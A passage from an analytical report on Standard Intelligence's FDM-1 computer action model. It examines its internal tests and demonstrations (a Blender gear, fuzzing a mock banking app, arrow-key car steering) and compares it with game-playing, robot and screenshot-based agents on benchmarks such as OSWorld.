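Other research supports the company's concern. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), which tested automated controllers in a game and on a simulated conveyor, notes that models trained without delay can perform much worse under realistic computing times. Training with some delay may not be enough either. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025), agents trained in simulations with delays of 0 to 20 time steps. One agent, which was not specifically designed to handle the timing of its observations, did much worse when the delays were always in the upper half of that range.

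Much longer delays can make a fast game unplayable. *Orak* (2025), which tests language models on games, normally pauses StarCraft until the model responds. When the game kept running, every model scored zero on the hard level. On the easy level, every model had a perfect score with pauses, but only GPT-4o kept its score without them. Speed was not the only factor, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini did worse than GPT-4o despite taking 19.6 seconds per step instead of 27.2.

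A developer can also train a model to account for delay. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes a small model that was trained on 395 browser games with a simulated three-second delay. Along with the picture, the model received a list of the actions it had already committed to, so it could learn to plan around them.

Standard Intelligence instead removed the lag, which is practical when the company controls both the model and the computer. Doing so would be harder on a customer's machine, where the screen image has to be sent over the internet before the model can respond. The company has not published results with a longer delay.

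### Retrying from a saved state

Forking captures the full state of a running virtual machine and copies it to a fresh one. Standard Intelligence uses it to start thousands of rollouts from the same point. If opening Blender and preparing a model took one minute, repeating that for 5,000 rollouts would use 83 hours of machine time, whereas with forking the system does it only once.

In *TClone*, Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) write that a useful copy of a running desktop must include its browser tabs, cookies, open windows, clipboard and network connections as well as its files. With two standard copying methods, copying the desktop took so long that their agents spent less than half of their running time on the language model. Their own system lets copies share memory until one of them changes it, which made forking up to 4.9 times faster than cloning a virtual machine. The FDM-1 post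 doesn't include fork times.

Forking also lets a model retry one step without repeating the whole task. Suppose a task has n steps, and the model completes each with probability p, whatever happened before. An uninterrupted attempt succeeds with probability pⁿ. If the system saves the state after every successful step and allows k tries at the next one, the probability becomes

(1 − (1 − p)^k)^n

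If a task has ten steps and the model has an 80% chance of completing each one, a single attempt succeeds 11% of the time. Allowing four tries per step from saved states raises the chance of completing any one step to 99.84%, and of completing all ten to about 98%. Without saved states, the model would need 37 full attempts to have the same chance of succeeding at least once.

This calculation assumes that a judge reliably recognises when a step has succeeded. The judge could be a person, a program that checks the result, or another model. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), for example, several candidate actions run on copies of the same desktop, and a judge model compares the actions using screenshots of their results. The table shows how much the calculated result depends on the judge, assuming that the judge always accepts a correct step.

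| Conditions for a ten-step task | Chance of finishing correctly |
|---|---|
| One try per step | 11% |
| Four tries per step, perfect judge | 98% |
| Four tries per step, judge accepts one in ten failed steps | 77% |
| Four tries per step, judge accepts half of failed steps | 31% |
| Four tries per step, perfect judge, but one step succeeds only 5% of the time | 18% |

As the last row shows, retries help less when a model consistently gets something wrong. If FDM-1 had never learned a particular shortcut, four copies of the machine would mostly produce the same failure.

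Branching from saved states can even work worse than starting over. *Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) compared the two approaches on five programming tasks, with five runs of each task and the same token budget per run. Agents that restarted from scratch succeeded in 17 of 25 runs, while agents that branched from saved states succeeded in 6. Saved states often contained a plausible but wrong partial solution, which the next agent kept building on. That agent also had to work out what the previous one had been doing. In one case, it used about 190,000 tokens, compared with about 90,000 for a successful fresh attempt.

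FDM-1 could avoid the second problem if the system copied the model's context along with the machine. The first is harder to avoid in a long office task, because a wrong number entered early may look fine until the end, whereas a misshapen gear tooth is easier to notice straight away.

Saved states worked better on a task Graviet and Shah built, whose progress was stored in a database on the machine. Restoring the full machine led to success in four of five runs, while restoring only the changed code never did. Progress in a modelling program similarly includes the open file, the selected faces and the camera position.

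Forking a desktop copies only the data on that machine. Blender keeps its work there, so a fork copies the unfinished gear. Onshape, an online CAD program, keeps designs on its maker's servers, so several copies of the desktop could edit the same design. *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing the state of AI agents, addresses this problem by saving and restoring local and remote data together.

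### Six internal tests

Standard Intelligence used its virtual machines to compare models trained on contractor data with models trained on internet videos whose actions its labelling network, the IDM, had inferred. It tested them on typing, verbal memory, symbolic memory, target accuracy, interface manipulation and CAD. Six charts show how performance changed as training runs got larger.

The company ran 5,000 rollouts of each task for every checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. That makes 30,000 rollouts per checkpoint, few enough for the 80,000 machines to run at once. If a model succeeds half the time, 5,000 independent rollouts give a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for 100 rollouts. The large number makes small differences between models easier to detect on these tasks, but it doesn't make the results more representative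 of other tasks.

| Test | IDM-labelled data compared with contractor data |
|---|---|
| Target accuracy | Better |
| Symbolic memory | Better |
| Interface manipulation | Better |
| Typing | Slower improvement |
| Verbal memory | Slower improvement |
| CAD | Charted, but not included in the company's written comparison |

Surprisingly, the company does not say how well the model does CAD work, even though it lists CAD first among the jobs it wants the model to do. It says only that the model can infer what people do in complex tasks such as 3D manipulation.

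Standard Intelligence presents the tests as evidence that its labelling network achieves "near parity" with contractor data. The tests suggest that inferred labels are good enough to train a useful model, but they don't measure the quality of the labels separately. The contractor recordings and internet videos also differ in their variety and in who made them. Inferred labels can hardly be more accurate than a log of the actual input, so the better results on mouse tasks must come from something else about the internet videos, most likely that they cover more programs and situations.

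A cleaner test would train both models on the same recordings. The company could have the labelling network infer the actions in some contractor recordings from the video alone, then train one model on the logged actions and another on the inferred ones. Any difference between the models would then come from the labels. The labelling network would have to learn from other recordings, since it might otherwise memorize the logged actions.

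The slower progress on typing and verbal tasks may have causes besides the labelling errors the company blames. Contractors may also have typed more than people do in online videos, or made recordings with sharper text.

The contractor line stops early, where the model began repeating recordings, so the charts can't show which data would be better for a much larger model if both kinds were plentiful. Standard Intelligence said it would consider mixing the two in future, which would make sense if contractor recordings can supply the accurate typing that the inferred labels lack.

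These tests are also the main evidence for the claim that FDM-1 "consistently improves with scale", though the company calls the trends early. Better performance on six short tasks is encouraging, but a model could get much better at hitting targets and remembering symbols and still be unable to finish a task that takes an afternoon.

### Making a gear in Blender

In the CAD demonstration, FDM-1 starts with a polygon and extrudes some of its faces, pulling them outward to add material. For example, pulling out every second side of a flat 40-sided disc gives it 20 teeth.

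FDM-1 worked from a few-shot prompt with no fine-tuning on Blender, and the team gave it a saved state at each step. AI Tools Atlas, a directory, says these states came after successful operations, such as selecting or extruding a face. That fits the company's account, though the directory is unreliable on other details.

The saved states could account for much of the success. Suppose each of 20 teeth takes two operations, one to select the face and one to extrude it. A model that gets each operation right 95% of the time would complete all 40 without a retry only 13% of the time. With four tries per operation and a perfect judge to pick the best one, it would finish more than 99.9% of the time. Models with quite different levels of skill could therefore produce the same smooth video of a finished gear.

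Repetitive work like this would be a sensible use for the model, since an engineer could make the first few teeth and check the model's work on the rest. But the company has not published the base rates it considers good enough for such work, so it isn't clear how often the engineer would have to step in.

The gear is also easier to make than the word "CAD" suggests. The teeth of a working gear usually have carefully calculated curved sides so that they roll smoothly against another gear's teeth. Pulling faces out of a polygon produces a shape with a gear's outline, which is fine for an animation but not for a gearbox. Engineers normally use programs in which they type exact dimensions, and typing was one of the skills that improved more slowly with internet video than with contractor data.

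Even so, the model had to select small areas of a 3D object and control how far each one moved using ordinary mouse and keyboard input, a task that is difficult for screenshot agents. It did this without task-specific training, which makes the demonstration better evidence of general ability than the driving one.

### Finding a bug in a banking app

The second demonstration was of fuzzing, which means testing software by giving it many unusual or random inputs to see whether anything breaks. FDM-1 explored a mock banking app, trying to reach as many unique states as possible, and one of those states exposed a bug.

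A state here is the condition of the whole app, such as a particular page with a form half filled in. Many bugs appear only after an unusual sequence of actions, such as starting a transfer, going back to change the account and then confirming. Checking each page separately would miss these bugs.

Random clicking rarely gets far into an app. Suppose a bug lies behind five screens, each with 20 things to click, and only one of them leads toward the bug. A program that clicks at random has a 1 in 3.2 million chance of reaching the bug without a wrong click. If a model trained on human behaviour picks the right item 30% of the time, its chance is about 1 in 400. The model also needs to vary its choices, because always doing the most common thing would take it down the same path every time.

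Forking should help here too. Once a rollout reaches an unfamiliar page, the system can copy the machine and explore many continuations without logging in and filling out the earlier forms again. Mistakes also matter much less than in ordinary work, because the test is worthwhile even if only one rollout in 10,000 finds a serious bug.

This makes fuzzing a good fit for an early model that can't yet follow written instructions. A team member said the task had been easy because FDM-1 was already "great at exploring websites". But the model outputs only keyboard and mouse events, so a person or another program has to spot any bugs and report them to the developers.

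One bug in one mock app cannot establish Standard Intelligence's claim that FDM-1 is "uniquely good at fuzzing". A useful comparison would give FDM-1, a random clicker and a screenshot agent the same apps and budget, then count the different bugs each found. The company has not published such a comparison.

### Steering a car with the arrow keys

Neel of Standard Intelligence collected 45 minutes of driving data around South Park in San Francisco, and his key presses served as the labels. According to TBPN Digest, the car had a driver-assistance device from Comma, set to a joystick mode that let arrow keys control the steering. After fine-tuning on this data, FDM-1 used a web interface to steer the car around a block.

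At each moment the model chose between moving left, moving right and doing nothing. It could not control the accelerator or the brake, so it could not slow down for a corner or stop for a person crossing the road. One commenter on Standard Intelligence's Hacker News thread thought the car passed much too close to a pedestrian and suggested repeating the demonstration in a parking lot with a mannequin.

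Pandey told TBPN that FDM-1 was not a general self-driving system and that nobody should trust it to drive unsupervised. Another Hacker News reader pointed out that openpilot, Comma's own software, can already drive a car. The interesting question is whether training on computer use reduces the data a model needs to learn to steer.

Standard Intelligence compared FDM-1 with a baseline that had the same video encoder but no pretraining on internet video. The company fine-tuned both on the same driving data and tested how well they predicted the human driver's key presses. FDM-1 started at 50% accuracy, which the company calls significantly higher than the baseline, and improved faster.

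The starting figure of 50% means little without knowing how often each of the three choices occurred, or whether the company adjusted the score for this. Guessing at random would be right a third of the time, but the choices are unlikely to be equally common. If the driver pressed nothing in 70% of frames, a model that never steered would score 70% even though it couldn't follow a bend. The gap between the two models is more informative because both were tested on the same mix of choices.

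That gap is reasonable evidence that pretraining helped. Neel attributed it to what FDM-1 had learned from video games. This is plausible because many driving games use the arrow keys, and their players also have to use a moving view of the road to judge when to turn.

The pretrained model also had a simpler advantage. It had already learned how to output keyboard actions, and that most frames need no new key press and people often hold a key for several frames. The baseline had to learn all this from 45 minutes of driving. If this were the only difference, the baseline would probably catch up as it trained, so FDM-1's faster improvement suggests that it had learned something more. To find out whether racing games were responsible, the company could remove them from the pretraining videos and repeat the test.

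The demonstration doesn't show that FDM-1 could drive somewhere unfamiliar. Neel collected the training data around South Park, and TBPN Digest reports that the model drove there too. Forty-five minutes of driving is long enough to circle a small block many times, so the model may have learned what to do at each corner.

Predicting a driver's key presses is also easier than controlling a car, because the model's own errors can build up when it is driving. The video shows that FDM-1 steered successfully at least once, on a route for which it had very similar training data.

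Standard Intelligence expects future models to do such tasks "zero shot", without any driving data. FDM-1 needed 45 minutes of it. That is very little for learning to steer from scratch, but the company has not reported how well the baseline, or an established vision model trained on the same data, would have controlled the actual car.

### Missing success rates and outside tests

Standard Intelligence hasn't given a success rate for any of the three demonstrations. It hasn't said how many gears the model failed to finish, how many rollouts it took to find the bug, or how often someone had to take over the steering. A team member described the other clips in the post as "just some of our favorite clips from internal evals", so they may not be typical.

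FDM-1 has no published score on a public benchmark. One such benchmark is XLANG's *OSWorld*, whose team runs each model on the official leaderboard under the same settings and publishes a record of what it did. A Hacker News reader asked how FDM-1 compared with Fara-7B, Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5, three models that people can use as screenshot agents, but the thread contains no answer.

It was reasonable not to test FDM-1 on OSWorld, which gives its 369 tasks as written instructions. FDM-1 had not yet learned to follow these, so a low score might have shown little about how well it controlled the mouse and keyboard. But the company could have adapted the benchmark by showing the model a recorded example of each kind of task. It could also have used a public test of dragging or a video game with an ordinary score.

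No outside group has reproduced any of the results, and Standard Intelligence's funding announcement in April 2026 added no new measurements.

The company was well placed to provide at least some of the missing figures, since it had already run 5,000 rollouts of each internal test. Running the gear task 5,000 times without saved states and 5,000 times with them would have shown how often FDM-1 could finish by itself and how much its success depended on forking. At a million rollouts an hour, the test system would complete both sets in less than a minute.

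## Other models that learn to act from video

In February 2026, Standard Intelligence called FDM-1 "the first fully general computer action model". Several other groups had already published models that turn images of a screen into keyboard, mouse or controller input. Whether FDM-1 was the first depends on how "computer action model" and "fully general" are defined.

### Testing the claim word by word

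If the term "computer action model" covers any model that outputs keyboard and mouse events, such models existed years before FDM-1. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining* (2022) introduced one that played Minecraft. In September of that year, the startup Adept introduced Action Transformer in *ACT-1* (2022), a model that used software by clicking, typing and scrolling in a web browser. Adept aimed to build a "foundation model for actions" that could use every software tool in existence.

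A narrower definition would include only models that take continuous video as input and aren't built on a language model. This would exclude screenshot agents, but the Minecraft model would still qualify. Standard Intelligence acknowledges that model in its post and says it differs from FDM-1 because it worked only in Minecraft and had about six seconds of context.

The word "general" could refer to the model's output, its training data or the tasks it can do. The company describes FDM-1's output as "expressive enough to model any action taken on a computer", which is close to true, excluding pens, touchscreens and game controllers. This kind of generality is useful, but it doesn't make a model skilled, since a program that pressed keys at random could also produce any action. Earlier models had it too.

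FDM-1's training data is probably broader than that of any earlier video-trained action model, since it includes film editing, programming and design as well as games. The claim that FDM-1 is general is weakest for the range of tasks it can perform, because it could not yet follow written instructions and the published evidence consists of six short tests and a few demonstrations. A screenshot agent that accepts requests in plain English is more general in the tasks it can take on, even if it can't rotate the view around a 3D object.

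FDM-1 appears to be the first model trained on continuous video of general computer use, with up to millions of hours of training video and room for more than an hour of video in context. *VideoAgentTrek* had already learned from videos of ordinary desktop software, but it reduced them to screenshots. Other groups had trained on continuous video, but mostly of games.

### Models that play games

Most of the models similar to FDM-1 play video games, which require fast reactions and are widely recorded. The most direct challenge to Standard Intelligence's argument is *Lumine* (2025), in which ByteDance trained a vision-language model to play the adventure game Genshin Impact from 1,731 hours of recorded play. The model finished an opening storyline that takes about five hours.

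Lumine receives an image five times a second and outputs actions for the next 200 milliseconds. Each output contains one mouse movement and a scroll amount, followed by six groups of up to four keys. The computer presses the groups in turn, holding each for 33 milliseconds. For example, Lumine can walk forward and jump by including W in all six groups and the space bar in the third.

Standard Intelligence lists gameplay among the activities that agents built on vision-language models cannot capture, but *Lumine* had shown three months earlier that such a model could play a 3D game in real time. FDM-1 can still react faster. Lumine receives one frame every 200 milliseconds, while FDM-1 receives about six in that time and can redirect the mouse halfway through what would be a single Lumine plan. This helps with fine dragging, but 200 milliseconds is close to a person's reaction time, so it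 is fast enough for most games.

ByteDance also worked on *Game-TARS* (2025), a single model trained to play many games with the same keyboard and mouse actions. It trained on more than 500 billion tokens, including recorded play, runs by other AI agents, and general text and images. To save time, it writes out its reasoning only at some steps. It doubled the previous best success rate on Minecraft tasks and came close to human level in web games it had not trained on. It also beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 at first-person shooters, though those models are now well out of date and were not designed for shooters.

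A month before FDM-1, NVIDIA researchers published *NitroGen* (2026), for which they collected 40,000 hours of public videos covering more than 1,000 games. Some streamers show a small picture of their controller in a corner of the screen, with each button lighting up as they press it. The researchers trained a network to read the players' actions from that picture, so it didn't have to infer them from the game.

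On games it had not seen, NitroGen's success rate was up to 52% higher than that of models trained from scratch. That is the best case, and the increase is relative, so a success rate of 25% would rise to 38%. NVIDIA released the dataset, the tests and the model's weights, so anyone can check the result.

| Model | Training data | Source of the actions | Output | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
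| FDM-1 | Part of 11 million hours of screen recordings | Inferred from the video | Keyboard and mouse | Six internal tests, no public benchmark |
| *NitroGen* | 40,000 hours of more than 1,000 games | Controller pictures in public videos | Game controller | Up to 52% relative gain on unseen games |
| *Lumine* | 1,731 hours of Genshin Impact | Logged | Keyboard and mouse | Finished a five-hour storyline |
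| *Game-TARS* | More than 500 billion tokens | Recorded play and AI agents' runs | Keyboard and mouse | Twice the previous best in Minecraft |
| *D2E* | About 1,300 hours of desktop recordings | Logged and inferred | Keyboard and mouse, then robot movements | 96.6% on a robot-arm benchmark |

FDM-1 can use up to an hour and forty minutes of video as context, which sets it apart from many of these models. NitroGen chooses its actions from the latest frame alone. In March 2026, Elon Musk described a joint project of his companies xAI and Tesla that would operate a computer from the last five seconds of screen video and input, with the language model Grok directing it. Five seconds of video is enough to steer a cursor, but it would not include a figure from a spreadsheet closed ten minutes earlier.

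### Logged actions or inferred ones

General Intuition, a company in New York, has an unusually large supply of logged input. It grew out of Medal, a service where players upload clips of their games, and split off after turning down a reported $500 million offer from OpenAI (Dina 2026, *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data*). Investors valued it at $6.2 billion in September 2026, when it began making its models available.

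General Intuition's chief executive, Pim de Witte, says that its models were trained on billions of videos labelled with actions and can act in real time in environments they have never seen. Medal is on track to receive three billion videos a year, according to *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models* (Takahashi, 2026). If the average clip lasts 30 seconds, that is 25 million hours a year, more than twice Standard Intelligence's collection. Even if only some of the clips have usable labels, General Intuition can collect true labels at a scale that would be too expensive with paid contractors.

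The labels are accurate because the recording software logs what the player pressed. This includes input that has no visible effect on the screen, which a labelling network cannot reliably infer.

But logged input comes only from people who run the logger. Medal's users play games, so their clips contain a lot of steering and aiming and very little office work such as bookkeeping. They also tend to save exciting moments. De Witte considers this an advantage, since the clips include many accidents and other rare events that a driving or robotics company would struggle to record. It is a drawback for learning office software, because a 30-second highlight doesn't show how someone prepares a report over an afternoon.

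Inferred labels are noisier than contractor recordings, but they make more video usable. Standard Intelligence can use a ten-year-old tutorial for a CAD program that no contractor has ever opened, provided its labelling network can work out what the presenter did. NitroGen's method falls in between, because the controller picture shows the real input but only a minority of videos have one.

Companies also need logged recordings to train a labelling network, so one with a large logged collection could train a labeller and add public video later. A company that has only public video must buy logged recordings first, as Standard Intelligence did. For general computer use, the best logged collection would probably come from workplaces, but Meta ran into trouble when it tried to record its staff.

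Comparing the game-playing models doesn't show how much learning from inferred labels hurts an action model's performance, because the models differ in too many other ways. Standard Intelligence's own comparison has the same problem.

### Evidence from robots

Robotics companies have tested more carefully whether video improves control. They have a strong reason to, because a robot demonstration usually requires someone to operate the robot by hand, while video of people is easy to get.

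Developers build many robot models by training a vision-language model to output movements. Since 2025, a growing number of robot models have started from a video generator instead. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes these as world-action models, which predict both what the camera will show next and how the robot should move.

The largest experiment is DYNA-2, which Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August. The company trained the same model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours of first-person video of people, none of which showed a robot. Each larger set included the smaller ones, and all had the same mix of sources, so any difference in results should come from the amount of video.

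The company first measured how well each version predicted robot movements in 39 tasks, before any training on robots. The error followed

error = 0.306 × D^−0.0713

where D is the number of hours of video. Ten times as much video therefore reduces the error by about 15%, and halving it would take about 17,000 times as much. Small differences in error can matter a lot in practice, however. After further training on at most ten hours of robot data per task, the average score on 14 real tasks rose much more steeply:

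| Hours of human video | Average score on 14 tasks | Turning a key in a lockbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% |

*A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, a commentary on the work, predicts that people will quote the striking lockbox result, in which the task went from 0% to 90%. That task accounts for most of the improvement from the last tenfold increase in video. It raised the average across 14 tasks by 6.4 points, out of a total increase of 8, while the other 13 tasks improved by less than 2 points on average. Dyna Robotics says that performance improves with every added hour "without hitting plateaus", but the last 900,000 hours made little difference for most of these tasks.

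Dyna also tested adding video without labels for the person's movements, which helped more when there was less labelled video. With 50,000 labelled hours, adding 50,000 unlabelled hours reduced the error on robot tasks from 0.340 to 0.120. With 250,000 labelled hours, adding 750,000 unlabelled hours reduced it only from 0.10 to 0.084.

When both were trained on the same data, an early version of DYNA-2 succeeded 1.55 times as often as Dyna's older model, which started from a vision-language model. This comparison is closer to a fair test of Standard Intelligence's argument against vision-language models than anything in the FDM-1 post, but outsiders can't repeat it because Dyna has not released the weights.

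In *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), Runway, a company known for generating video, tested whether the training video needs to show robots. It trained models from scratch on either ordinary web video or recordings of robots that people were operating remotely, then fine-tuned both. With models trained on 1,000 hours of video, the robot placed objects an average of 16.1 centimetres from the target with web video and 16.0 with robot video, a difference far too small to matter in a test with 93 pairs of attempts.

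More video helped only modestly. According to *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, the object ended up about 18 centimetres from the target with 10 hours of video. With a hundred times as much video, the error was about 16 centimetres, which is still enough to put a cup beside a tray instead of on it.

The finished Praxis-1 has 27 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts on RoboLab-120, a public test in simulation. The previous best open model, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), has 7 billion parameters and scored 42.9%. The best open model built on a vision-language model, π0.5, scored 28.0%.

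These scores suggest that starting from video works well, but they don't isolate its effect because the models also differ in size, robot data and fine-tuning. Some video-based models do worse than π0.5, including DreamZero, which scored 25.7% with more than four times as many parameters.

*OpenWAM*, a Stanford project, kept more of the design the same. It further trained an existing video generator on more than 10,000 hours of robot video while adapting it to use only past frames. This raised its success rate on LIBERO-Long, a set of longer tasks for a simulated robot arm, from 68.4% to 97.8%. The generator had already learned from a lot of ordinary video, so the gain came from using video closer to the task and from restricting the model to past frames. This is some reason to expect that recordings of computer use would prepare a model for office work better than general video does.

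A humanoid robot from the company 1X runs an inverse dynamics model each time it acts, whereas Standard Intelligence uses one to label real recordings before training FDM-1. As 1X (2026) describes it, a model with 14 billion parameters first generates a video of the robot doing the requested task. The inverse dynamics model then works out which movements would produce that video, and the robot carries them out.

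This lets the robot compare several possible futures before it moves. When 1X generated eight videos of pulling a tissue from a box and chose the best, the success rate rose from 30% to 45%, though with around 30 attempts per task, that difference could be luck. Planning 5 seconds of movement also takes about 12 seconds of computing, so FDM-1 could not steer a car with this method.

### What robots can tell us about desktop software

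In one respect, learning from video should be easier for a model that uses a computer than for a robot. A robot with a gripper has to translate a human hand's movements into its own. FDM-1 uses the same keyboard and mouse as the person in the recording, so it can copy their actions directly once those actions are labeled.

The physical world is more consistent than software. A dropped cup falls in any kitchen, so a model can learn something about all kitchens from a video of one. But the same key can do different things in different programs. Pressing E extrudes a face in Blender and types a letter in a word processor. Programs also share menus, scroll bars and many shortcuts, which a model can learn from almost any recording. To learn the rest, it needs video of the particular program or a very similar one.

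Office work also requires a different kind of accuracy, because a digit is either right or wrong, while a robot can place a towel slightly too far left and still succeed. None of the robot experiments tests reading small text.

The robot models predict future video as well as movements, while FDM-1 predicts only actions. When Dyna compared the two approaches, predicting both gave better results on all 39 robot tasks at every amount of data, and the version that predicted only movements overfitted badly as the data grew. If the same were true on a desktop, FDM-1 would lack the part of the method that helped most. Its encoder is first trained on screen video with parts hidden, which may provide some of the same benefit, but Standard Intelligence hasn't published a comparison.

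*D2E* provides the most direct link between desktops and robots. It pretrained a model on about 1,300 hours of desktop recordings, mostly of games, then adapted it to robots. The model succeeded in 96.6% of attempts on LIBERO, the benchmark family that includes LIBERO-Long, and 83.3% on CANVAS, a navigation test. This resembles FDM-1's driving test, but with public benchmarks. The results make Standard Intelligence's claim about transfer to the real world more plausible, but they don't show that such a model can do office work, because moving through a game is more like moving through a building than filling in a form.

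Black Forest Labs has begun to test its robot model's methods on games, partly with computer-using agents in mind. It also paired the fast robot model with a slower reasoning model for planning, and got up to 54% more successes per dollar. A similar pairing could suit FDM-1, with a language model reading the request and deciding what to do while FDM-1 drags and scrolls.

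## How agents that read screenshots have progressed

In February 2026, Standard Intelligence argued for FDM-1 partly on the grounds that screenshot agents built on vision-language models (VLMs) could not act on more than a few seconds of context, process video at a high frame rate, carry out long tasks or "scale to competent agents". Developers have since released several generations of these agents, and their results contradict most of these claims, though the one about video has held up better.

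### How much context they can use

"A few seconds" of context is roughly right for continuous video. A million tokens hold 14 seconds of full-HD video at thirty frames per second, if each frame takes as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra uses for an image of that size. But screenshot agents work from occasional images and written notes, so the same number of tokens can cover hours of work.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, describes an agent that filed a travel expense claim in 493 steps across five applications. At step 139, the agent opened an old expense report to find the employee's cost centre, which appeared nowhere else, and at step 290 it entered the cost centre in the new claim. The claim had a wrong location for a daily allowance and lacked some images, so the agent received 76% of the available credit.

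Newer models are better at finding details in long texts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 96.3% on a test of finding the right one of eight similar passages in a text of 512,000 to a million tokens. The company's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8%. The test contains only text, and remembering what was on a screen may be harder.

### Short desktop tasks

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) presented a revised version of the lab's 2024 benchmark. An agent gets a written instruction and a Linux virtual machine, and a program checks the result. In the original benchmark, the median task takes a person about two minutes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, concluded that a near-perfect score would mean a model can do simple, realistic tasks in Linux.

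People scored 72.4%, though on the original tasks. Future Humanism (2026), a website about AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed that figure in March 2026 with 75%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results up to August, shows how quickly scores rose. The models in this table used only screenshots, mouse and keyboard:

| Date of result | Model | Tasks completed |
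|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 63.3% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had 50 steps per task and the others had 100. The highest score on the full list is 90.2%, from an agent that can also run code.

When Standard Intelligence announced FDM-1, screenshot agents were already close to the human score on one of the few computer-use tests that have one. In December 2025, Agent S3 reached 72.6% on this test by attempting each task ten times and choosing the best attempt. A member of Standard Intelligence wrote on Hacker News that models should face the same benchmarks as people, but the company has not published a result on this test.

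### Workflows that take people hours

XLANG's OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, and they include filing expenses, applying for a visa and editing video. Agents use desktop programs and 31 websites, which the researchers host themselves so that every agent sees the same pages.

Tasks average about 27 checkpoints each. An agent completes a task only if it passes all of them, but it earns partial credit for each one it passes, weighted by that checkpoint's value. In the June paper, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks and earned 54.8% partial credit.

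Scores have since risen a lot, but developers have measured them under different conditions. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, warns that the June and August versions of the benchmark differ in both tasks and grading. OpenAI and Google used a subset that works offline, and Anthropic changed some tasks and grading for Claude Fable 5.1. The *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, lists two quite different results for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting.

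| Model | Partial credit | Full completion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG's own run, June version |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Google's best of three runs, offline subset |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI's run, offline subset |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic's run, modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI's run |
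| Claude Opus 5, higher result | 77.7% | 44.3% | Listed by Snorkel AI, difference unexplained |

The two partial-credit results for Claude Opus 5 differ by 9 points, so the order of the top models means little. The closest to a fair comparison is on the offline subset, where OpenAI lists 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. Neither leaderboard has an OSWorld 2.0 score for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

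Partial credit can make an agent look more useful than it is. If Claude Opus 5 completed 44.3% of tasks and earned 77.7% overall, it earned about 60% on average on the tasks it didn't complete. A person would have to find and complete what was missing, which may take nearly as long as doing the whole task. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 43% on the tasks it didn't complete, so unfinished work has improved too.

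In June, XLANG broke down the results of four models by task length, and none completed any of the 17 tasks that take a person more than 163 minutes. That breakdown predates Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Allowing more steps helped, at least up to a point. According to Snorkel AI, raising the limit from 150 to 500 steps increased Claude Opus 4.7's full completion rate from 4.6% to 13.9%.

Agents often failed because they forgot a constraint, guessed when they should have asked the user, or submitted work without checking it. They rarely failed because they couldn't operate the software. Every model XLANG analysed spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Standard Intelligence argues that screen recordings teach models to recover from mistakes, so this would be a good test for FDM-1.

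### Whether they have become competent

These agents have improved, contrary to the prediction that they wouldn't scale. The best full completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 rose at least from 20.6% to 31.4%, and perhaps more than doubled, in about half a year.

Costs may be falling as well. XLANG's run of Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or $351 per completed task. Simular, another company involved in the benchmark, reports that its own agent cost $15.70 per task and completed 28.25% of tasks. That is about $56 per completed task, though the two runs may have used different versions of the benchmark.

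The newest models do have scores on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. Snorkel AI lists 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are weaker evidence of how well the models operate a screen, because only 34% of the public tasks that XLANG examined used graphical software as the main tool.

These agents are also not ready to replace an office worker. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on real work from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

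### Fast at finishing, slow to react

Based on simulated response times on the offline subset of OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median task in the full benchmark takes a person 96 minutes, so GPT-6 Astra is probably faster than most people, although it often leaves part of the work undone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it handles spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed", according to Fortune (2026).

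FDM-1 might well be slower at this kind of work. It learned from people working in real time and types one key at a time, so its natural pace should be close to a person's. A language model, however, can write a short program that fills a thousand spreadsheet cells at once.

But a screenshot agent can finish a long task quickly and still be slow to react to a change on the screen. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) report that on OSWorld, an average of 6.51 seconds passes between observing the screen and acting. FDM-1 would receive 195 frames in that time.

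### Screens that keep moving

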